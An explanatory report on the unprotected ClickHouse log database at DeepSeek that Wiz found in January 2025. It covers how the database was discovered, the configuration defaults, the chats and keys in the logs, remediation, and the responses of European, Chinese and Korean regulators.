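# The exposed DeepSeek database that Wiz found in January 2025

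## How Wiz found the database and why anyone could open it

On 29 January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot. Wiz had warned DeepSeek before publishing, and DeepSeek soon closed outside access.

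DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, builds large language models and offers a free chatbot that runs on them. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, and within about a week the chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Many people were now typing questions into a service that few of them had heard of at New Year. Fortune (2025) connected the turmoil in technology shares that month with fears that Chinese advances would cut into the profits of American and European companies. Wiz, which Silicon Canals described as a New York startup, sells tools for finding weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. Its research team decided to examine DeepSeek because the company had become prominent so suddenly.

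The database ran on ClickHouse, open-source software that the Russian company Yandex developed to analyze very large tables quickly. Companies often use it to store logs, which are records of the requests a program handles and the errors that occur. A chat service produces log entries constantly, since every message from a user is a request. People and programs query ClickHouse in SQL, the standard language for retrieving and changing data in a database.

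Other computers reach a database like this through ports, which are numbered channels that each accept one kind of connection. Web pages normally travel through port 80, or port 443 when the connection is encrypted. Authentication is a check, such as asking for a password, that a system makes before it lets someone in. Wiz found that this database could be reached through an open port without authentication. Security researchers call this an exposure, meaning that outsiders could reach the data, whether or not anyone did. Unauthorised access means that an outsider actually read, copied or changed the data.

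### From thirty subdomains to a list of tables

Gal Nagli, a security researcher at Wiz, published the steps in order. Wiz first examined DeepSeek's attack surface, which is everything the company had that outsiders could reach. Nagli looked for subdomains, the names a company puts in front of its main domain to label separate services. Wiz used passive discovery, which relies on public information, and active discovery, which sends out queries, and found around 30 internet-facing subdomains.

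Most of them looked harmless. They hosted the chatbot's web page, a status page and the documentation for DeepSeek's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. A business like DeepSeek has to keep such pages public.

Nagli then looked beyond ports 80 and 443 and found two less common ports, 8123 and 9000, open on two DeepSeek hosts whose names began with "oauth2callback" and "dev". The port numbers strongly suggested ClickHouse, whose guide to running the software lists 8123 as the port for its HTTP interface, which works through a web browser, and 9000 as the port for its own client program.

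ClickHouse's HTTP interface includes a page, at the path "/play", where a visitor can type SQL and read the results. Wiz opened that page in a browser, ran the command SHOW TABLES, and got a list of the database's tables without entering a password. One table, log_stream, held the chats and secret keys that made the discovery serious. Wiz wrote that it ran no intrusive queries beyond this kind of listing.

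Wiz says it found the database "within minutes" of starting. Opening it required neither a stolen password nor an unknown flaw in ClickHouse, and the software was working as configured. Wiz is the only source for these details. Its post includes a picture of the table list, and the news reports repeat the post. DeepSeek closed the database after the warning, which supports the central claim that it had been open.

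Wiz describes one database at two addresses, but some coverage got the number of databases wrong. TechRadar's *DeepSeek security breach* put "critical databases exposed" in its headline, although the article describes only one. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* correctly describes a single database on two subdomains, and InfoQ (2025) also gets the number right. The mistake is easy to make because two internet names can lead to the same server. Wiz does not explain why this database had two names.

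Wiz's summary lists both addresses with port 9000, and InfoQ repeats them in that form. However, the browser page Wiz used belongs to ClickHouse's HTTP interface, which uses port 8123 by default. The longer walkthrough in Wiz's post mentions both ports, which resolves the apparent mismatch.

### Reachable from outside, and no password

Nagli could see that list of tables in his browser only because the server both accepted connections from the public internet and required no authentication.

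If DeepSeek had kept the server on a private network, reachable only by its own machines and staff, or had put a firewall in front of it, Nagli's check of the unusual ports would have found nothing open on those two hosts. The missing password would still have been bad practice, but Wiz could not have discovered it from outside.

If every account on the server had required a strong password, Nagli would still have found ports 8123 and 9000 open on the public internet and could have guessed that ClickHouse was running on them. But the SHOW TABLES command would have returned an error. Wiz's published method doesn't include guessing passwords, so the investigation would have ended there, with at most a note to DeepSeek that its database should not be reachable from the internet.

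Either a password or a private network would have stopped Wiz. If a public server is protected only by a password, an attacker can still try stolen or guessed credentials, or exploit a flaw in the database software. Anyone who has broken into another machine on a private network can get to the data if the database there has no password. Careful operators therefore use both. *Introduction to ClickHouse use and table design*, a guide for engineers at GitLab, which makes software-development tools, forbids blank usernames and passwords in ClickHouse. The reason given is that a connection without a username falls back on an account named "default", which has no password.

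Altinity, a company that runs and supports ClickHouse for customers, argued for restricting network access in a blog post soon after the DeepSeek news. ClickHouse is popular and uses standard ports, so unprotected copies are easy to find by scanning the internet. Altinity advised keeping the database off the internet altogether, or at least accepting connections only from approved addresses. Altinity has a commercial interest in careful ClickHouse management, but Nagli's search of one company's hosts, which was much like the scanning Altinity described, supports its point.

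Both controls depend on somebody knowing that the server exists, which is the purpose of an inventory of internet-facing systems. The inventory lists every host that outsiders can reach and what each is supposed to run, and the company regularly scans those hosts from outside for anything else. DeepSeek had around 30 public subdomains, so its list would have been short. The two host names were also odd names for a log database. "Dev" usually labels a machine that developers use for testing, and an OAuth 2 callback is the address to which a sign-in service returns a user after login. A reviewer who found a log database at either name would have had good reason to ask why it was there. Nobody outside the company knows whether DeepSeek had such a list or reviewer.

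### What ClickHouse allowed by default

A newly installed ClickHouse server normally could not be reached from the internet. Altinity (2019) listed the network connections of a default installation, and ports 8123 and 9000 both accepted connections only on the loopback interface, which means only from programs on the same computer. Altinity called this "a good setting to limit attacks from remote clients".

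One line in the configuration file, listen_host, controls where the server accepts connections from. According to ClickHouse's settings reference, setting it to "::" makes the server answer requests from every host. In *Can't listen on ipv4* (2023), a thread on ClickHouse's discussion group, a user had made the equivalent change for IPv4, the older type of internet address, and asked why connections were still failing. A basic test connection to port 9000 at the server's public address succeeded, but a proper ClickHouse connection timed out.

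The default for passwords was much looser. The "default" account had no password, which Altinity called "a significant security vulnerability" in its post about DeepSeek. This did limited harm on an ordinary installation, where only the machine itself could use the account. It became dangerous when an administrator allowed connections from other machines but forgot to set a password.

Many companies instead install ClickHouse as a container image, which packages the program with the files it needs. Software such as Docker then runs the container in partial isolation from the rest of the machine. This setup was also closed to the internet by default. According to ClickHouse's guide to its image, the database is at first accessible only through Docker's internal network. To let other computers reach it, an administrator must connect a port on the host machine to a port in the container, or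 let the container use the host's ports directly.

Until early February 2025, the published instructions showed how to do this without setting a password. The example command connected ports for both the HTTP interface and the client program, and the next line sent the database a query with no password. Someone who followed the example on a machine with a public address and no firewall could have ended up with a database that, like DeepSeek's, was reachable from the internet and required no password.

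The default changed within days of Wiz's report. Altinity wrote that ClickHouse's developers "rapidly reacted to the news" with a patch that cut off network access for the default account, and that they applied it to five releases, the three most recent and two with long-term support. On 6 February, eight days after the report, *Merge pull request #2537 from ClickHouse/ClickHouse-docker-library* (tianon, 2025) updated the container image's instructions to match. It added a password (the placeholder "changeme") to the example command and a warning that the default account had no network access unless the user set a password. The text of that change does not mention DeepSeek, so the link to DeepSeek rests on Altinity's account, which the timing supports.

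The repair overwrote the file of user accounts each time a container started. Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers, often supplies that file as read-only, so on some installations the start-up script failed and ClickHouse did not start. The developers then added a way to turn the new behaviour off. The guide now describes a setting that skips the account set-up and, with the stock configuration, again lets the default account connect over the network without a password.

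ClickHouse has kept the stricter default. According to its current guide, a default account without a password can still be used only from the local machine. In a later article about a security-hardened image, with an example that uses version 26.2, ClickHouse tells users that setting a password enables network access to the database. At least for people who use the official image unchanged, whether the database can be reached over the network now largely depends on whether it has a password.

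### The likely mistake

Both ordinary installations and containers were closed to the internet by default, so somebody at DeepSeek, or some configuration that DeepSeek used, probably opened the server to outside connections. But until February 2025, an administrator who did nothing could end up without a password. The most probable explanation is that someone made the database reachable, perhaps so that colleagues or other DeepSeek systems could use it, and never secured the default account.

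In its post, Altinity attributes the exposure to Docker Compose, a tool that starts a group of containers from a single file, and writes that deployments of that type "were not protected, and it played out badly for DeepSeek". Altinity offers no evidence that DeepSeek used Docker Compose. The open ports don't show that it did, since 8123 and 9000 are standard for ClickHouse however a company installs it.

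Other explanations also fit what Wiz saw. An engineer might have removed a password during testing and forgotten to restore it, or a firewall change might have exposed a server that had been private. Wiz gave no cause in its post, and DeepSeek has never publicly explained why the database was open.

It is also uncertain whether the new default would have protected DeepSeek. If an administrator had used the patched image, opened the ports and set no password, Nagli could still have found the ports, but outsiders could not have used the default account. However, the patch changed how the official container starts up, so it would have made no difference if DeepSeek had installed the server without a container or had written its own account settings for one.

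## What the logs contained and what an intruder could have done

Wiz picked out five columns of the log_stream table as particularly revealing. The timestamp column gave the time of each entry, starting on 6 January 2025. The span_name column contained references to DeepSeek's internal API endpoints, the addresses where its programs accept requests. (A "span" is one step in handling a request.) The _service column identified the DeepSeek service that produced the entry. An outsider who read only these three columns would not have seen any conversations, but could have begun to work out how DeepSeek's systems fitted together.

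Wiz found chat history, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems in the string.values column, all in plain text. The _source column also held chats and keys, along with directory structures (the layout of folders on a machine) and records about the chatbot. According to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*, the prompts Wiz viewed were in Chinese, though Wiz thought there could be prompts in other languages.

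An API key is a secret string that a program presents to prove it may use a service. The damage from a stolen key depends on whose it is. Silicon UK reported that the keys in the logs belonged to users. A thief could have used a customer's key to send requests to DeepSeek's models at that customer's expense. Wiz listed "API Keys" and "API Secrets" but did not say who owned them. Any that belonged to DeepSeek might have given an intruder access to other company systems.

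### Why the logs held chats and keys

Engineers keep logs mainly to find out why something failed. If a message to a chatbot produces an error, an engineer investigating it will want to see exactly what the server received, because an unusually long prompt or an odd character may have caused the error. The request contains the prompt and often earlier messages in the conversation, which the model needs for context. A request from another company's program also contains that customer's API key. Software that records whole requests therefore collects conversations and keys, even if nobody particularly wanted them.

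The ride-hailing company Uber did this on a very large scale, and its slides about its logging system summed up the approach as "ingest everything, index nothing" (Uber, 2020). By default, the system kept every field of every log and prepared only the popular ones for fast searching. Engineers looked at fewer than 5% of the fields, but nobody can know before a fault which field will explain it.

Secrets also get into logs by accident. *SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 161 software defects that exposed sensitive information. One was in Redisson, which connects other software to a database. Its code for turning a database address into text included the connection password, which then appeared in error messages and logs.

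### A resemblance to Uber's design

Two of DeepSeek's column names match Uber's design for storing logs in ClickHouse, which its engineers published in *Fast and Reliable Schema-Agnostic Log Analytics Platform* (Wang and Li, 2021). Each log is a set of named fields. Uber's table puts the names of the text fields in a column called string.names and their contents in string.values. It also keeps the complete original log in a column called _source, so that engineers can retrieve it without reassembling the fields. Uber in effect stores each log twice, but compression keeps the storage cost acceptable.

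DeepSeek's table had columns named string.values and _source, and Wiz found chats and keys in both. Wiz described _source as showing the origin of log requests, but the contents Wiz listed would also fit a full copy of each log entry. The name _source is weak evidence on its own, because Elasticsearch, another system for storing logs, also uses it. The name string.values is better evidence because it is less common. ClickHouse recommends different column names for log tables, such as Timestamp and SeverityText.

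We can still only infer that DeepSeek adapted Uber's design. Wiz did not publish a full list of columns, string.names is not among the five it described, and Wang and Li's article does not mention span_name or _service. If DeepSeek did adapt the design, an engineer who removed chat text from one column would have left a second copy in the other.

### Reading, changing and going further

Wiz wrote that the exposure allowed "full database control and potential privilege escalation within the DeepSeek environment". This claim covers reading the logs, changing or deleting data, and getting further into DeepSeek's systems. The evidence for each is quite different.

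Wiz showed that outsiders could read the logs. The SHOW TABLES command returns only table names, so Wiz must also have looked at some entries to know that they contained chats and keys. *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* (Satter, 2025), a Reuters report, said the chat logs "appeared to capture prompts" from users of DeepSeek's free assistant. Wiz did not say how many entries it read, but it said it did nothing intrusive beyond "enumeration", which suggests it read few. The page it used accepted any SQL query, so an intruder could probably have copied the whole table.

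Wiz inferred that an outsider could also have changed or deleted data. It did not report testing this, which would have meant tampering with another company's records. The inference is good because an anonymous visitor would normally get the default account, which, according to ClickHouse, "has all the rights and permissions" unless an administrator restricts it. An intruder with those rights could have erased log_stream or added false entries to it. That would have hampered DeepSeek's engineers, but Wiz gave no evidence that the chatbot depended on this database.

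Wiz could have listed the account's permissions with the command SHOW GRANTS, which alters nothing, but its post does not mention doing this. "Full" control may also be slightly too strong, because the default account in a standard installation cannot create or manage other accounts through SQL, according to ClickHouse.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that an intruder could have moved from the database into the rest of DeepSeek's systems, which Wiz called only "potential". An intruder could have tried the keys in the logs, but Wiz does not report trying any. Its post gives a different example, an SQL query that reads files from the server.

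### Whether the database could read the server's files

Wiz wrote that attackers could "potentially exfiltrate plaintext passwords and local files" with a query of the form SELECT * FROM file('filename'). ClickHouse's file function treats a file on the server as a table. According to the function's documentation page, *file*, the filename is relative to a directory that the administrator sets in user_files_path, for example /var/lib/clickhouse/user_files/. ClickHouse's *Files* describes a second version of the function, which returns a file's contents as text and starts from the same directory.

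ClickHouse states that a related function, which lists the files in a directory, must be given a path within user_files_path when it runs on a server. ClickHouse's *Local File dictionary source* explains that a similar limit on another feature is there "to prevent DB users from accessing arbitrary files".

With the usual setting, an intruder could have read only the files in that one directory, where engineers put data they want to load into the database. The machine's password file and private login keys would normally be elsewhere on the disk. But if somebody at DeepSeek had pointed user_files_path at a folder that held much more, the same query could have read that too, which is why Wiz's sentence ends with "depending on their ClickHouse configuration". Wiz did not publish DeepSeek's setting and probably did not know it.

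The sentence seems to have read differently at first. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted it at the time with the command SELECT LOAD_FILE('{FileName}') and without the qualification about configuration. LOAD_FILE is a function in MySQL, a different database. Wiz apparently later replaced the command with the ClickHouse one and added the qualification. The mistake suggests that Wiz wrote the example from general knowledge of databases and had not tried it on DeepSeek's server, which fits its statement that it ran no intrusive queries.

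Some coverage presented the possibility of extracting passwords as a fact. Zafar wrote in a heading of *DeepSeek Left Database With Chat History, Internal Secrets Out In Public* that the database "Enabled Plaintext Password Extraction", but Wiz did not report extracting any passwords.

### A small share of DeepSeek's traffic

The entries began on 6 January, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. If a million entries arrived evenly over those 23 days, the table grew by about 43,000 a day, or one every two seconds. That is very little for a chatbot that was among the most popular in the world by the end of the month.

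Estimates of DeepSeek's audience in January differ widely. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* reports an average of 22.2 million daily users, citing the tracking service Aicpb.com. TrendForce's *China’s DeepSeek Hits 20M Daily Active Users, Reaching 40% of ChatGPT’s Base* (2025) reports that the app had reached almost the same number 20 days after its launch on 11 January. Business of Apps puts the average since launch at only 1.8 million. Even on that low estimate, one message per user per day would be about 40 times the table's daily average.

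DeepSeek's own figures are firmer but come from a month later. On 1 March the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported that DeepSeek had published a day's statistics for the service running its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February, according to the copy in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the models took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion across the website, the app and the API. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.)

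Converting tokens into requests requires guessing how long a request is. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes a production workload that averaged 13,000 input tokens and 2,100 output tokens. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most outputs in its data were about 10 to 1,000 tokens long. The table below applies these lengths to DeepSeek's totals.

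| Basis | Messages or requests a day | Multiple of log_stream's daily average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million users, one message each (Business of Apps) | 1.8 million | about 40 |
| 22.2 million users, one message each (KrASIA) | 22.2 million | about 510 |
| February input, 13,000 tokens per request | 47 million | about 1,100 |
| February output, 2,100 tokens per request | 80 million | about 1,800 |
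| February output, 1,000 tokens per request | 168 million | about 3,900 |

DeepSeek (2025) stated that each of its server nodes produced about 14,800 output tokens a second. At 2,100 tokens per answer, one node would finish seven answers a second. If each answer created one log entry, in less than two days the node would create as many entries as the table held. ClickHouse could have held far more. Wang and Li reported that one ClickHouse node took in 300,000 logs a second in Uber's tests.

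So log_stream almost certainly did not record everything that DeepSeek's users did in those weeks. It might have belonged to a test system, given the host name "dev", although some prompts seemed to come from real users. It might have covered only a few of DeepSeek's many services. The _service column suggests that more than one wrote to it, but Wiz did not say how many. DeepSeek might also have kept only some requests, such as one in a thousand or those that failed.

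Another possibility is that DeepSeek deleted most entries soon after they arrived. A single age limit for all entries would not explain the gap, because entries from 6 January were still there, but DeepSeek could have kept some kinds of entry longer than others.

The even spread is only an assumption. The app had about 285,000 downloads in the week of 13 to 19 January and more than 110 million in total by 9 February, according to QuestMobile, an analytics firm cited in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. If the table grew with the traffic, most of its entries came from the last few days. A count of entries by day and by service would settle much of this, but Wiz has not published one and DeepSeek has not described the table.

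Wiz counted a million log entries but never said how many people they involved. One person's long conversation could produce dozens of entries, while an entry about an internal error might involve no user at all. *What Is DeepSeek AI?*, from the security company Trend Micro, wrongly describes a leak of data "belonging to over one million users".

### Limiting what a leaked log can reveal

Some controls reduce the loss even when an outsider gets into the database, and the most useful is to keep secrets and chat text out of the logs. Software can mask a key before writing the entry, perhaps leaving the last four characters so that engineers can tell keys apart. It can also record a prompt's length, an error code and a request number instead of the prompt itself. Leaving out the prompt makes it harder to trace a fault that depends on the exact wording.

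It is easy to miss something when masking secrets. Zhang and colleagues asked AI systems to repair their 161 defects, and the best fixed only 39.1%. In 62.1% of the failed attempts, the system produced a valid patch that still left sensitive information exposed. The same mistake would be easy to make in a table like Uber's, because a key masked in string.values would remain in _source. It is safer to remove the secret before the entry reaches the database.

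Deleting logs sooner leaves less to steal. If the entries arrived evenly, a seven-day limit would have cut log_stream from a million entries to about 300,000. ClickHouse can delete rows automatically at a set age, and Wang and Li list purging old logs among the jobs that Uber automated. A shorter limit does less to protect keys, since a thief can use a key from yesterday's log until somebody replaces it.

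ClickHouse also lets administrators limit what each account can do, down to particular tables, columns and rows. The program that writes logs needs permission only to add entries. With only that permission, anyone who stole its login could not read the chats. An engineer tracing faults needs only read access, which would prevent accidental deletions.

Separate accounts would have helped DeepSeek only if it had also restricted or removed the default account. ClickHouse advises administrators to restrict that account once they have created the other accounts they need, and ClickHouse's *How do I remove the default user?* shows how to delete it with a three-line configuration file. If several ClickHouse servers work together, the administrator first has to set up another way for them to authenticate, because they connect to one another through the default account unless configured otherwise.

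## The lockdown and what it left unresolved

Wiz found the database within minutes. According to Silicon UK, Wiz was unsure at first how to contact DeepSeek, which reportedly had no public relations staff. It eventually sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but the database was soon locked down.

Companies can make such warnings easier by publishing an address for security reports, often in a file called security.txt at a standard location on their websites. Without such an address, a researcher must either keep looking for the right person or tell many people about a database that is still open.

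Accounts differ on how quickly DeepSeek secured the database. Silicon UK reported that the problem was fixed within half an hour of Wiz's messages. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, told Reuters that DeepSeek "took it down in less than an hour". CyberScoop wrote that the fix came "within hours". All three could be true if DeepSeek fixed it within half an hour, or the outlets may have counted from different messages. Wiz's post gave no times and said only that DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure". Some coverage attributed that phrase to DeepSeek, which did not immediately respond to Reuters.

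Nobody replied to Wiz, so only the timing connects its warning to the lockdown, but coincidence is unlikely. DeepSeek may have set a password, blocked the ports or switched off the server. Any of these would have kept outsiders out, and Wiz did not say which it saw.

### How long the database was open

Wiz did not say when it found the database. It went looking because of the attention R1 was getting, so the search probably started after the model's release on 20 January, nine days before Wiz published its findings.

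The start of the exposure is even harder to date. The oldest log entries were from 6 January, but DeepSeek might have exposed the server later, or exposed it earlier and deleted older entries. If outsiders could reach the database from 6 January until about the time of Wiz's post, it was open for roughly 550 hours, and a half-hour response would account for about a thousandth of that time.

The lockdown ended the exposure, but it could not undo any unauthorised access that had already happened. Wiz read some of the data in good faith and told DeepSeek, but anyone who found the database earlier might have copied the table and said nothing. Finding out whether that happened, and limiting any damage, is part of remediation, the work that follows a lockdown.

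### Whether others found it first

Luttwak believed that other people had found the database too, according to Satter. He inferred this from how easy the search had been. Wiz did not publish any evidence that anyone else had accessed it.

Experiments with honeypots, decoy systems that researchers leave open to see who tries to access them, support part of the inference. In May 2020 Comparitech, a website that reviews security products, put a fake database online without a password. It ran on Elasticsearch, which companies also use to store logs. The first unauthorised request arrived in less than nine hours, and 175 arrived in about 11 days. In 2021 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, set up 320 honeypots with deliberately weak security, some of them databases. Attackers broke into 80% of the honeypots within a day and all of them within a week.

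Neither experiment used ClickHouse, and attackers may search for it less often than for better-known targets. A request to a port also doesn't mean that anyone read a table, because many scanners only record which software responds. To read DeepSeek's chats, an intruder would have had to recognise the database, list its tables and query the right one, as Wiz did.

DeepSeek was attracting hostile attention at the time. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that the company had paused new sign-ups that week after what it called a "large-scale malicious attack". There is no evidence that the attack involved the database, but the attack makes it more likely that other people were examining DeepSeek's systems.

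There is also weak evidence on the other side. Some attackers delete the contents of an open database and leave a ransom demand, as eventually happened to Comparitech's decoy. DeepSeek's table still held more than a million entries when Wiz opened it, so it had probably not been attacked this way, though a thief who only copied the data would have left the table unchanged.

If the database was open for more than a few days, someone else's scanner very probably found the ports. It is much less certain that anyone else read the chats. Some companies scan the whole internet and keep the results, which might show when ports 8123 and 9000 were first open on DeepSeek's two hosts. Wiz cited no such records.

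### What full remediation would have required

The most urgent job after the lockdown was to replace the API keys in the logs, since closing the database did not stop copied keys from working. DeepSeek could have cancelled its customers' keys, but their programs would have stopped working until the customers installed new ones. It would also have needed to search the logs for its own keys and passwords. The first news reports do not mention whether keys were replaced, but they appeared too early to show what DeepSeek did in the following weeks.

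DeepSeek was in a much better position than Wiz to find out who else had accessed the database. By default, ClickHouse records queries in a table called query_log, with the time, the text of the query and the network address it came from. DeepSeek could have asked Wiz for its addresses, excluded Wiz's queries and its own, and examined the rest. A query from an unfamiliar address that selected all of log_stream would have been strong evidence of theft.

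An empty result would have been less conclusive, because a visitor with the default account's usual rights could have deleted rows from query_log or switched off logging for a query by adding a setting to the request. DeepSeek would therefore have needed a second record that the visitor could not change, such as a firewall's or cloud provider's log of connections. A large transfer to an unknown address would have looked suspicious even if query_log held no matching query. DeepSeek has not published the results of any such review.

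Closing the ports would not necessarily have removed anything an intruder had left behind. ClickHouse can run a "materialized view", a stored query that processes new rows as they arrive and writes the result to another table, which can be a link to an outside web address. An intruder with enough rights could have used one to send each new log entry to their own server. Blocking incoming connections would not have stopped this, because the database would have been making outgoing ones. Wiz did not report finding anything like this, but a careful engineer would have checked for it.

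The same engineer would have checked any system that the leaked keys could open, looking for unfamiliar logins, new accounts and changed files. If the records were incomplete, rebuilding the database server from a clean copy might have been easier than proving that nobody had altered it. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company did either of these things.

Telling users would have let them protect themselves in ways DeepSeek could not. DeepSeek could cancel a key, but it had no way to undo the exposure of a conversation. Only the person who typed a prompt would know that it contained, say, a work password or a description of an illness. That person could change the password, or at least be wary of a stranger who seemed to know about the illness. Neither Reuters nor Silicon UK mentioned a notice to users in their reports on the exposure.

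### When the law requires notification

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, accidentally or unlawfully, to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. If the owner of an exposed database finds it and can show that nobody else opened it, there is a good argument that no breach occurred. DeepSeek could not have argued this, because Wiz had opened the database and read some of it.

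Under Article 33, a company must report a breach to the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send an incomplete report first and add details later. Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The company must keep an internal record of every breach, including those it need not report.

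The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, says in its breach notification guidelines that a company is "aware" once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. In one example, an outsider accidentally receives a customer's data and sends the company proof. Wiz's message was similar, so the 72 hours would probably have begun when someone at DeepSeek read it and checked the database.

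Under the guidelines, the risk may also be low if the data went only to a recipient the company can trust. If the query records had shown that Wiz was the only visitor, DeepSeek would have had a reasonable case for not reporting. Without reliable records, it would have had to consider what a less trustworthy visitor might do with the chats and keys.

All this assumes that the GDPR applied. It covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, and DeepSeek had European users. But the prompts Wiz saw were all in Chinese, and Wiz did not say whether the logs identified anyone or where the users lived. If the table held no data about people in the EU, DeepSeek had nothing to report under the GDPR.

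If the database did hold such data, DeepSeek would have had to notify more than one authority. A company with an EU headquarters normally deals with a single lead authority, but under the board's guidelines, a company with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. DeepSeek did not even name an EU representative until late May 2025, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the legal response to the company.

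Chinese law is more clearly relevant, since the prompts were in Chinese. Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law applies when a leak has occurred or may have occurred, a lower threshold than the GDPR's. The company must act at once and notify both the authorities and the people concerned, although it need not tell individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm. Securing the database within half an hour would help DeepSeek qualify for that exception only if nobody had already copied the data.

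DeepSeek is not known to have issued any notification about this database. That is only weak evidence that it issued none, because companies usually report breaches to regulators privately, and many regulators do not publish the reports.

### What the regulators examined

Several regulators were questioning DeepSeek in the same week, and some accounts confused these inquiries with responses to the exposure. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the exposure prompted inquiries from Italian and Australian regulators. But the Italian authority, the Garante, sent its questions on 28 January, the day before Wiz published its findings.

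The Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website, and on 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing their data. The ban was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj.

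In the Italian case, the Garante cited Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data secure, but its complaint was that DeepSeek stored data in China. A server's location does not determine whether it is password-protected.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January, the day of Wiz's post, to ask how it processed the data of people in Ireland. Nolan reported this request separately from the exposure. Christakis and Raj found no public information about what followed.

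On the public record, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission went further into DeepSeek's practices than the Italian or Irish authorities did. On 31 January it asked DeepSeek who was responsible for personal data, what data the company collected and why, how it used and stored them, and whether it shared them. Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters* lists these as the main points. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country on 15 February.

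The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's services partly to improve security, but the commission replied that this did not require sending the prompts. The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. It apparently multiplied 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count a regular user many times.

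These transfers to business partners were deliberate, unlike the database exposure, which was a mistake. The commission also recommended better safety measures across all of DeepSeek's systems for processing personal data. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* explains that the commission issues "correction recommendations" for clear violations of the law and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is unclear. The advice on safety measures was an improvement recommendation, so it was not a finding that DeepSeek's security had broken Korean law.

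Neither of those reports on the April findings mentions the database. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) comes closest, reporting that DeepSeek had "addressed several cybersecurity vulnerabilities" that foreign media had criticised. The database would fit that description, but so would other weaknesses researchers reported in DeepSeek's products that winter, and the article does not name any of them.

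DeepSeek resumed downloads in South Korea on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the commission's recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says the acceptance was partial. DeepSeek had to report its progress within 60 days, and the commission planned at least two checks. Its reporting could have covered changes to the company's security, though the commission had not asked specifically about ClickHouse.

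Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the Korean case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The occasion was the final of a "Proactive Administration Best Case Competition", so the commission may have been presenting the case as a success rather than issuing a new ruling. The entry's short description covers DeepSeek's data-processing practices, voluntary suspension and corrections, but leaves unclear whether the commission ever examined the open database.

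Some outsiders still had difficulty reaching DeepSeek. Its European privacy policy now names a representative for requests about personal data, but that isn't a contact for security researchers. In September 2026 the Korean commission told DeepSeek to improve its handling of privacy requests after the company answered Korean users' questions in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

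## What the case shows about security at fast-growing AI services

Wiz ended its post by arguing that many AI companies had become critical infrastructure providers without the security that normally comes with that role. It said that discussions of AI security focused on "futuristic threats", while "the real dangers often come from basic risks" such as a database left open by accident. It concluded that AI companies should meet the security standards expected of public cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and storage.

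The word "critical" does not fit DeepSeek very well. When Wiz published, the app was free and less than three weeks old, and most people who lost access could have switched to another chatbot. The exposure was serious because the logs held private conversations and keys. A company that collects such data has to protect it even if nobody depends on its service, so Wiz had good grounds for criticising DeepSeek whether or not the service was critical.

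### Growth as the cause

Wiz suggested that companies overlook security when people adopt AI quickly. That could easily happen, since engineers facing a jump in demand start new servers in a hurry, open ports so that colleagues can look into faults, and put off the security review. But Wiz offered no evidence that this happened at DeepSeek, and the dates fit this explanation only loosely. The oldest entries in log_stream came from 6 January, a few days before the app's launch and two weeks before R1's release. If the server was already open then, the mistake came before most of the growth.

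Much older companies have made similar mistakes. Fortune (2023) reported that an AI team at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The team was sharing training material for image recognition with other researchers, using a feature of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, that creates links to stored files. Wiz found this exposure too. Microsoft said the exposure involved no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

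Microsoft was nearly 50 years old and had long experience of running a cloud service, so the problems of a fast-growing start-up can't explain its mistake. But an AI team made the mistake, so Wiz could still argue that AI teams work in a hurry even inside old companies.

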